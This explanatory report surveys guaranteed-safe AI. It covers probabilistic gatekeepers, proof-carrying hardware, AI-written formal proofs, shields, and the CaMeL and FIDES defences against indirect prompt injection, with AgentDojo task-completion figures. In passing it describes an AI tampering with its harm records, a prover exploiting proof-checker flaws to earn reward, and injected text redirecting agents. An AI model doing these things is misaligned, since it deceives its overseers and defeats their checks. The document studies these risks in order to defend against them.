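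Committees of theories can be very large, so Bengio and colleagues drop the implausible ones. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and every observation raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicted what happened. The gatekeeper ranks the theories by the resulting posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier ones. If four theories have probabilities of 70, 25, 4 and 1 percent and α = 0.1, the gatekeeper keeps the first two, because 25 is more than a tenth of 95 but 4 is less than a tenth of 99. With α = 0.005, it keeps all four.

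Bengio and colleagues proved that

chance of harm under the true theory ≤ highest chance of harm under any retained theory

holds for every action at every time, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, as long as

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

If the true theory is initially one of 1,024 equally likely candidates and we want 95 percent confidence, α has to be below about 0.00005. Once the true theory has almost all the probability, a rival is eliminated only after the data favour the truth by more than 20,000 to 1. If every observation favours the truth by two to one, 15 observations are enough. Even if the true theory has a prior of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1,005 such observations eliminate a rival with the same prior. But if two theories disagree only about an action that nobody has taken, other data never separate them, and the gatekeeper may refuse that action indefinitely.

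The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list. This assumption is reasonable for a game with known rules, but nobody can write down a list of theories that is sure to contain a correct description of the world. Bengio and colleagues hope that later work can replace complete theories with partial explanations, much as people imagine specific ways a risky decision could go wrong.

The same method may help against an AI system that tampers with the record of its own harms. Under one theory, the harm signal might turn on when harm occurs, and under another, when someone records harm. Both theories predict the same observations while the records are accurate, so if α is small enough, the gatekeeper very probably retains both until the records first fail. If tampering is itself a harm under the first theory, the gatekeeper has grounds to block the first attempt.

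Bengio and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Ten yes-or-no features describe each lever, and a hidden list determines which features increase the reward, so there are 1,024 possible theories about what is on the list. The player wants high rewards, but if a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

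With α close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a gatekeeper that averages over all theories. The theorem guarantees 95 percent reliability only when α is close to 0, where the system did hardly anything useful.

For comparison, the researchers also gave one gatekeeper the true theory. With a strict limit, it had almost no deaths and generally earned more than the averaging gatekeeper. So better knowledge of how the machine worked would recover at least part of the loss. But even with the true theory, a limit that is too loose leads to many deaths. If each of 25 actions has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the player dies in 93 percent of games.

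A computer can easily update 1,024 probabilities. For realistic sets of theories, Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the probabilities with neural networks, which make mistakes. They ask how to ensure that the AI system proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator. If it has, people again depend on a network whose behaviour nobody can verify, this time inside the gatekeeper.

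### Machines that refuse to run unproven code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to build the gatekeeper into hardware. They start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. This is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Their "provably compliant hardware" would run only software with such a proof. Drones, laboratory equipment and AI chips would each contain a secure component that checks formal conditions before the device acts, and further rules would govern changes to those conditions.

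Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and release it with drones. The AI system would output only designs with a proof of safety, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without one. An attacker would have to get past every barrier. Tegmark and Omohundro would let untrusted AI systems write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. The checker can be tiny, since one for the formal language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python.

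Most of these programs would be ordinary code rather than neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. The AI system would write the code itself, or interpretability tools would extract it from the weights. If this worked, it would remove most of the tradeoff, because developers could train a network as capable as they liked and then deploy a verifiable copy. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and slow progress in explaining how such models work makes it unlikely soon. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a system may need human-level general intelligence to turn what it knows into code, and that some researchers think waiting until then would be too late.

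Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that proof is "the only path" to controllable AI on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorems. Under the completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it that a powerful AI system may find.

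For a fully described finite machine, this is correct if proofs can be any length, since checking every state counts as a proof. But engineers usually know only that they haven't found a proof, and a system may be safe even though its shortest safety proof is too long for anyone to write down. So the theorem doesn't show that every unproven system has a flaw. It still makes sense to prefer designs with short proofs when a capable attacker is looking for flaws, because people can then know that those flaws don't exist.

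Proofs about software also assume that the hardware behaves as modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys. They admit that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any device, and that a device that disables itself when attacked is easy for attackers to shut down. They list a formal model of tamper detection among the open problems.

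### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Engineers who work with formal methods have been among the sharpest critics of these proposals. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather see researchers study the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. Stating these assumptions helps outsiders find mistakes but doesn't make the assumptions correct.

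The usual objection is that a proof needs complete rules, and nobody has these for living things or societies. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a disease can take years to develop.

Defenders answer that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with no friction. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, the energy

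E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from the resting point, however long it swings, and we know this without calculating its path. Engineers can design machines to have invariants of this kind. The answer is much weaker for a human body or an economy, which nobody designed to have a simple invariant that guarantees safety.

Another answer is to choose specifications that avoid the difficult science. Dalrymple and colleagues list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" as an achievable goal. Such a machine could accept only sequences with a digital signature from a biosafety board. The proof would then cover only the machine, and wouldn't require predicting what a new virus does to people, as critics took the proposal to mean. The board would still make the biological judgements, and it can make mistakes. The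 machine would also refuse every harmless sequence that the board hadn't yet reviewed. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI system verifies that the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. The critics' objection applies in full to that version.

Even with perfect knowledge of the laws of nature, a prediction needs data about the current state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply. Such facts are hard to collect. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

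A conservative model can deal with missing data by allowing for every value the data might have. But if the model allows for any patient being allergic to penicillin, a gatekeeper would refuse penicillin to everyone who hadn't had an allergy test, and for many risks no comparable test exists. Conservative models therefore keep the guarantee valid but lead to more refusals, as in the example with two models.

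Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is only partly convincing, because a system needs only one route that works and can correct its course along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. The system's knowledge may also exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it.

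### Design rules and hostile designers

Engineers build safe bridges by following design rules based on theory, tests and generous safety margins, without simulating every atom. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI want to write such rules in a proof assistant, so that an AI system can design a bridge and prove that the design follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the AI.

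But these rules were made for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A hostile designer could search for a bridge that follows every rule and collapses anyway, and the proof of compliance would still be correct. Defenders agree that today's rules are too weak for this. They want proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attackers, so someone has to specify what those attackers can do. It is feasible to prove that a program connected to the internet itself behaves as intended, but proving that it never triggers an unknown flaw in someone else's server would require a world model that includes that server.

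Accidents raise the same question of what to include in a model. In 2024, a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. In a simple circuit diagram, power supplies never fail, so a proof based on one would have shown the ship to be safe. A model of the ship's basic physics would be far too large to analyse. Engineers have to choose a level of detail in between, and the guarantee covers only the failures they thought to include.

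Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this dependence with monitoring. While the system runs, a separate component checks whether the world model's predictions are coming true. If they aren't, a backup controller takes over. The backup can't always switch the system off immediately; a car on a motorway, for example, has to reach a safe place first. It therefore needs its own proof, under weaker assumptions. Developers can also verify a system for a short period at a time and shut it down safely if they can't renew the guarantee. Both measures work best when problems show up quickly, and they offer little protection against harms like drug side effects that appear ten years later.

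### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million in backing. David Dalrymple, co-lead author of the framework with Joar Skalse, designed the programme and ran it until 2026. The original plan, from early 2024, had three parts. The first would build languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs, the second would train AI systems to use them, and the third would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids. The aim was to show that frontier AI could create economic value under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

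In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second part just before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. Many of the skills a specialised team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive soon without one. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. He also said that those running the programme were still as convinced of its vision as before.

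ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. The programme was meant to show that access to AI through a gatekeeper was much safer than through an ordinary chat interface. But ARIA concluded that developers would release high-risk AI openly, which it had earlier thought they might not do. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can run an equally dangerous model without one.

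Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. First, frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved the £18 million meant for training AI systems into the software tools. Second, a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. A call for proposals that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

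Neither reason is a technical failure. Nobody in the programme built a gatekeeper for a frontier model and found that it blocked too much or let harm through, so we can't infer from the programme's history how much a gatekeeper would reduce a model's capability. The first reason is encouraging, because AI systems are learning to work with formal proofs without special funding. The second concerns whether governments and companies would agree to use gatekeepers, which is separate from whether gatekeepers work.

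The move to cybersecurity leaves the hardest objection untested. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections. A firewall deals mostly with software and communication rules that people wrote, so a world model for it can be close to complete. Models of energy grids and supply chains also have to cover weather, markets and human decisions. ARIA justified the move by citing the growing threat of AI-driven cyberattacks and the faster feedback in information technology. A successful firewall would be valuable, but it would be little evidence that anyone can model a hospital or an economy well enough to guarantee safety.

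There is good evidence that guarantees work for software of this kind. Ammann points to HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the human labour needed for such proofs, which has grown steeply with the size of the system. Ammann's programme depends on AI now being able to do most of this work.

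The new plan still aims to cover physical systems eventually, including medical devices and power electronics. But for epidemiology, climate and economics, it suggests the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. A consistent model of an epidemic contains no contradictions, but it may still predict the wrong number of deaths.

Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that proofs would let rival companies or countries check one another's AI systems with very little trust, as inspections do under nuclear treaties. But a proof describes a design, and outsiders need some way to know that a machine follows it. Someone who uses a chat model over the internet can't tell from a published proof whether the provider is running the system it describes. Critics had raised this problem, and Ammann also lists it as unsolved, suggesting that cryptographic methods and secure hardware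 could be adapted to address it. Until that works, the users of a guaranteed system still have to trust the company that runs it or an inspector with access to its computers.

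## Does more capable AI make guarantees easier to obtain?

ARIA dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems partly because general-purpose models were already learning to write formal proofs. Finding a proof takes skill, but a simple program can check one. If better AI systems find more proofs and the same program checks them all, people get more guarantees as AI improves, without having to trust the systems that found the proofs.

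### Finding a proof and checking it

You might have to try dozens of numbers to factor 8,051, but you can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq apply the same idea to mathematics. Every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small part of the software, called the kernel, checks each step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes them as 2m and 2n and adds them to get 2(m + n). The kernel confirms that the equation is correct and that the result is twice a whole number. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

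In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calls writing proofs one of the best applications for language models. Hallucinations don't matter because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 wastes computing time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted if the checker's kernel is correct. It will never prove some true statements, though a better model will prove more of them.

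### Proofs by questioning

A written proof is something the verifier simply reads. In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which the verifier can also ask questions. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* gives an example with two graphs of 1,000 points each. A powerful but untrusted prover claims that the graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. There are 1000! relabellings, a number with 2,568 digits, so nobody could write out a proof that rules them out one by one. The verifier can instead do the following:

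1. Secretly choose one of the two graphs at random and shuffle its labels.
2. Show the shuffled graph to the prover and ask which of the two it came from.
3. Repeat this 20 times, and accept the claim only if every answer is right.

If the graphs are different, the prover can always tell which one the verifier chose. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled graph gives no clue, so the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times is about one in a million, however powerful the prover is.

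Interactive proofs can establish far more than this. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* recounts Adi Shamir's result that they cover every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. With two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can compare their answers. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), checking a computation of T steps then takes a little more than the time needed to read the input, plus an amount that grows only as a power of log T.

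Shamir's theorem also applies to neural networks. If NP and co-NP differ, some safe ReLU networks have no short written proof of safety, but a prover could still convince a polynomial-time verifier by answering its questions. However, every known method may require exponential work from the prover in the worst case. A more capable AI system doesn't have exponentially more computing power, so this result doesn't make large networks verifiable in practice.

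### Models that prove their answers

A model's accuracy on a test doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. They tested this on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both.

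For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. As a proof, the model can supply the numbers −1 and 3, because

−1 · 84 + 3 · 30 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. An answer of 12 fails because 12 doesn't divide 30, and an answer of 3 fails because any sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

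Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this. One training method has the model imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted, and another rewards it whenever the verifier accepts. The best model in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* proved its answer for 96 percent of inputs. For the other 4 percent, the verifier rejects the answer, so users know not to rely on it. Amit and colleagues stress that the verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model, so it would also hold for a larger model or one trained to deceive.

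For such tasks there is no tradeoff, because a better model proves more answers and the guarantee stays the same. But someone must be able to define a correct answer and write an efficient verifier for it, which nobody can do for "harmless advice". In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well, so people don't have to design one by hand, but a trained verifier can make mistakes. People can also act as the verifier, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that they may get some checks wrong, whereas the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

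### The old cost of verified software

Engineers have had proof checkers for decades, but writing the proofs took too much work for ordinary software. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about one working day for every two lines of code. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler.

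AI has also increased the demand for proofs. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) observes that people understand less of the code that AI agents write, so they need some other assurance that it is correct.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier studied compact proofs about small transformers, were among the authors. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, and the work took a few weeks.

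The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each library comes with small test programs that pass an input to its code and may check the result. Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of these tests into statements about every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of the test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

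The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has about 154 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. If a bug appears only when eight particular bytes have one exact value, purely random testing at a million inputs per second would take about 580,000 years on average to find it. Real fuzzers do better by tracking which inputs reach new parts of the code, but they can't show that no bug remains. While working on the proofs, Claude found and patched bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proof for a patched library covers the new version, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old one.

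The guarantee also depends on a model of the computer. Anthropic assumed a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux, with each program running as a single thread. Most laptops and servers use other processors, and compiling a library for them produces different machine code, which these proofs don't cover. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the most common type of processor in PCs. That project also combined frontier models with expert guidance.

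Proving that a program doesn't crash is a much weaker guarantee than proving that it is correct. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would meet the no-crash requirement unless an assertion caught the mistake. Claude failed to find proofs for some of the test programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those so that others can try.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

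Claude has also written very long proofs in pure mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. The final version is 129 pages long and relies on much earlier work. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a project to translate a proof of the theorem into Lean, which people expected to take years.

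Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of Claude agents completed a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of computer-checked mathematics, at about 60,000 lines of Rocq. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

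Claude translated a detailed human proof rather than discovering a new one. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half", but it is the half that matters most for guarantees. Engineers often have an informal reason to believe that a program works, but turning that reason into a formal proof takes too much work.

People who want to rely on the result have very little to review. The theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a program confirmed that Claude's statement of it matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library. Claude also had to define many advanced concepts for the proof. Even if one of those definitions were wrong, the theorem about whole numbers would be just as certain, as long as the kernel accepted the whole proof.

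### What people still have to check

A theorem about software depends on many more definitions. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the proofs themselves need no outside review, but people still have to check the specification, the model of the machine and the proof checker. A mistake in any of these can make the guarantee worthless. By contrast, a bug report is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the program on the reported input and watch it fail.

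Keles agrees that proving properties of compiled code helps, because people no longer have to trust the compiler or a model of the programming language. But they still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Researchers had years to examine seL4 and CompCert, and those systems still turned out to have bugs. Keles roughly estimates that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is far more than people can examine with the same care.

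A verified program can still fail because of errors in software the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, which the proof didn't cover.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a more alarming case. Lean's logical definition of one text operation returned an empty string for a certain input, while the compiled version returned the whole original text. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, which can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, because the false proof used an option that lets a proof rely on compiled code, which Lean records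 as an extra axiom. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so this bug doesn't affect it.

Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, so AI systems can already help find flaws in proof checkers. If training rewards a model for every proof that the checker accepts, the model may learn to exploit such flaws instead of proving the theorem. More capable provers therefore threaten guarantees unless the checker also becomes more reliable. But the checker is small and shared, so people can concentrate on improving it. The developers of Lean (2026) recommend checking proofs with several independently written kernels, because disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. Within five days, Lean's maintainers fixed the flaw that Trail of Bits reported.

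Models of machines and languages are larger, but people can test them. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They compared each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. So far, 4,071 functions have passed review, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. The comparisons can miss rare differences, so the guarantee again rests partly on testing. Still, a correction to a shared model improves every later proof that uses it. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a stricter method, in which engineers proved a property of a simplified model and then proved that the real C++ function behaves the same way as the model.

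Specifications are harder to share. If reviewing one takes an hour, reviewing those for all 239 test programs would take one person six weeks, perhaps longer than Claude needed to write the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to generate specifications automatically. Its tool, rocq-dove, takes code written in Rocq and produces a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. This works well when new software is supposed to behave like old software, but a faithful translation also preserves the original's mistakes, and new behaviour needs a new specification.

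Keles is right about what "verified" can mean, which is a good reason to publish a list of assumptions with every proof. The objection doesn't bring back a general tradeoff, because most of these errors don't become more common as the prover improves. It is strongest for user-facing software. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, and no formula defines what makes a seat right. Better provers don't help where no such definition exists, as with most requirements for a chat model.

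### Cheaper guarantees about AI models

Claude's proofs establish properties of the libraries, not of Claude, so the same model could write a correct proof and then give someone dangerous medical advice. Proofs about a trained network are also harder to find. Claude could follow a published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a trained network comes with no informal argument to translate into a formal one.

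Longer proofs also help less with neural networks, because each ReLU that a verifier has to split can double the number of cases. A proof 900 times as long may therefore cover only about ten more ReLUs. AI can't overcome this growth by writing longer proofs, although it might find a shorter argument that people have missed.

AI is likely to help most where the main obstacle is human labour. For example, an AI system could write software that checks the output of neural network verifiers, which would catch wrong answers like those in the annual competition. The system would need to prove the checker correct only once, and people could then use it for many networks. AI systems could also search for explanations of how a network works. In the method of Gross and colleagues, a wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, so people could accept explanations from a system they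 don't trust. The small errors that add up across layers would still be a problem.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with ordinary code also looks more realistic than it did in 2023, at least for tasks that people can specify. An AI system could write a scheduling program together with a proof that it never double-books a room, and only the program would run.

Some precise claims about a model don't require a definition of harm. Hammond and Adam-Day list two kinds of proof for such claims from earlier research. A "proof of inference" certifies that an output came from a particular model on a particular input, so a user could know that a company is running the model it promised. A "proof of learning" certifies that a developer trained a model with certain data and settings. Either could support an agreement between companies or countries, but a dangerous model could pass both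 checks.

Such proofs need verified software of their own. The Ethereum Foundation describes Lean proofs about part of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. It lists what people still have to trust, including the official model of RISC-V, the tools that convert the code and the model into Lean, and the theorem statements.

Evaluations may also become easier to check. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies a type of interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a small part of the data and accepts claims that are close to true. An auditor with little computing power might use this to check a developer's claim about a model's error rate. An error rate describes average behaviour on a chosen set of inputs, so verifying it wouldn't rule out a rare input that causes a disaster.

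## What does an AI agent lose when its actions are provably restricted?

A gatekeeper checks each action before it takes effect, so its guarantee holds whatever the model proposes. But it may also block useful actions, and researchers have measured how many fewer tasks several kinds of agent complete under such restrictions.

### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a monitor, called a shield, that blocks any action after which the agent might be unable to avoid violating the specification.

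Suppose a robot has to cross a grid of two rows and three columns, from the top left square to the top right. The top middle square is icy, and a robot that steps onto it may slide into a hole beside the grid whatever it does next. A monitor that blocked only moves into the hole would act too late. A shield avoids this by working backwards from the hole before the robot starts:

1. Mark the hole as unsafe.
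2. Mark every square on which each available action may lead to a marked square. This adds the icy square.
3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. The starting square stays unmarked, because the robot can safely move down.
4. On each unmarked square, block the actions that may lead to a marked one.

The robot now has to use the bottom row, which takes four moves instead of two. If a wall closed off the bottom row, the robot would never reach its goal.

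Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, and it lets in up to two litres per second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. They proved that such a shield enforces its specification and blocks an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the model. A more precise model would allow more actions. For example, if the inflow never exceeded one litre per second, the valve could safely open at 96 litres.

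How much computation a shield requires depends on the specification and the model of the environment, not on how capable the agent is. Shielding works in a world simple enough to model, but nobody has a model of everything an agent might find in emails and on web pages. Designers of language model agents therefore often make the narrower guarantee that untrusted text can't determine what the agent does.

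### CaMeL

A language model agent acts by calling tools, such as functions that read email or make payments. It can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in the text that the tools return, so whoever wrote that text may be able to redirect the agent. This is called indirect prompt injection. Training and filters reduce the risk of these attacks but aren't guaranteed to prevent them.

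One simple restriction is to give the agent only the tools its task needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes using the verified seL4 kernel to enforce this on banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under attack. With this restriction, the share of successful attacks fell from 48 to 7 percent. Restricting tools can't remove the risk entirely, because an agent that has to pay a bill needs a tool that makes payments.

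CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also controls how the agent uses its tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a small task, in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a plan as a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
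2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the channel's messages in a variable, and the privileged model never sees them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so Bob's address counts as untrusted.
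5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The channel's messages can't add a step to the plan, whatever they contain, but they may still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address. A policy that allows sending only to trusted recipients would block a message to that address. It would also block the message when the address is right.

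### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main property control-flow integrity. It means that the agent's tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. If the plan contains branches, untrusted data may determine which one runs but can't create a new one. CaMeL also enforces its policies on the inputs to each tool.

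The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent's answers are correct or that its plan is good. An email could still cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary. If the user asks for something harmful, or the privileged model writes a plan that doesn't match the request, CaMeL carries out the plan unless a policy forbids it.

Private information can also leak through the agent's choices. If an agent reads a medical letter and then books a hospital appointment, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the letter. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) deliberately excludes such leaks from the guarantee for FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. Preventing them would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

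People also have to trust the interpreter, the labels and the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports cases in which CaMeL's interpreter lost track of labels, and presents an alternative whose interpreter comes with a proof in Lean. Roughly, the proof shows that changing secret inputs doesn't change the probabilities of the public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. This removes the need to trust the interpreter, but someone still has to label each data source correctly.

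### The price on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with a basic planner that reads every tool result directly. Both planners label each value as trusted or untrusted and record who may read it. A combined value is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

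Once the basic planner has read an untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policies stop it from taking most important actions. FIDES instead hides untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does, but its planner still sees trusted results and can adapt to them. With GPT-4o as the model, the planners completed the following percentages of tasks when nobody was attacking them:

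| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Share of tasks that are data-dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner without policy checks, but found no genuine successes against either planner once the checks were added. On average across the four settings, the unrestricted agent completed 84 percent of tasks and FIDES with policy checks completed 50 percent, so the guarantee reduced task completion by 34 percentage points.

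FIDES lost about 24 of those points even without policy checks. In that mode, the planner was free to open its variables and finish the task, so this part of the loss comes mostly from the model's difficulty working with hidden data. A better model reduced it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, and its average lead over the basic planner with policy checks doubled from 8 to 16 points.

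The remaining loss is harder to avoid. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final answer works for all possible data. FIDES lost about 46 points in both the banking and Slack settings, where more than 40 percent of tasks are data-dependent, and 16 points in the workspace setting, where few are.

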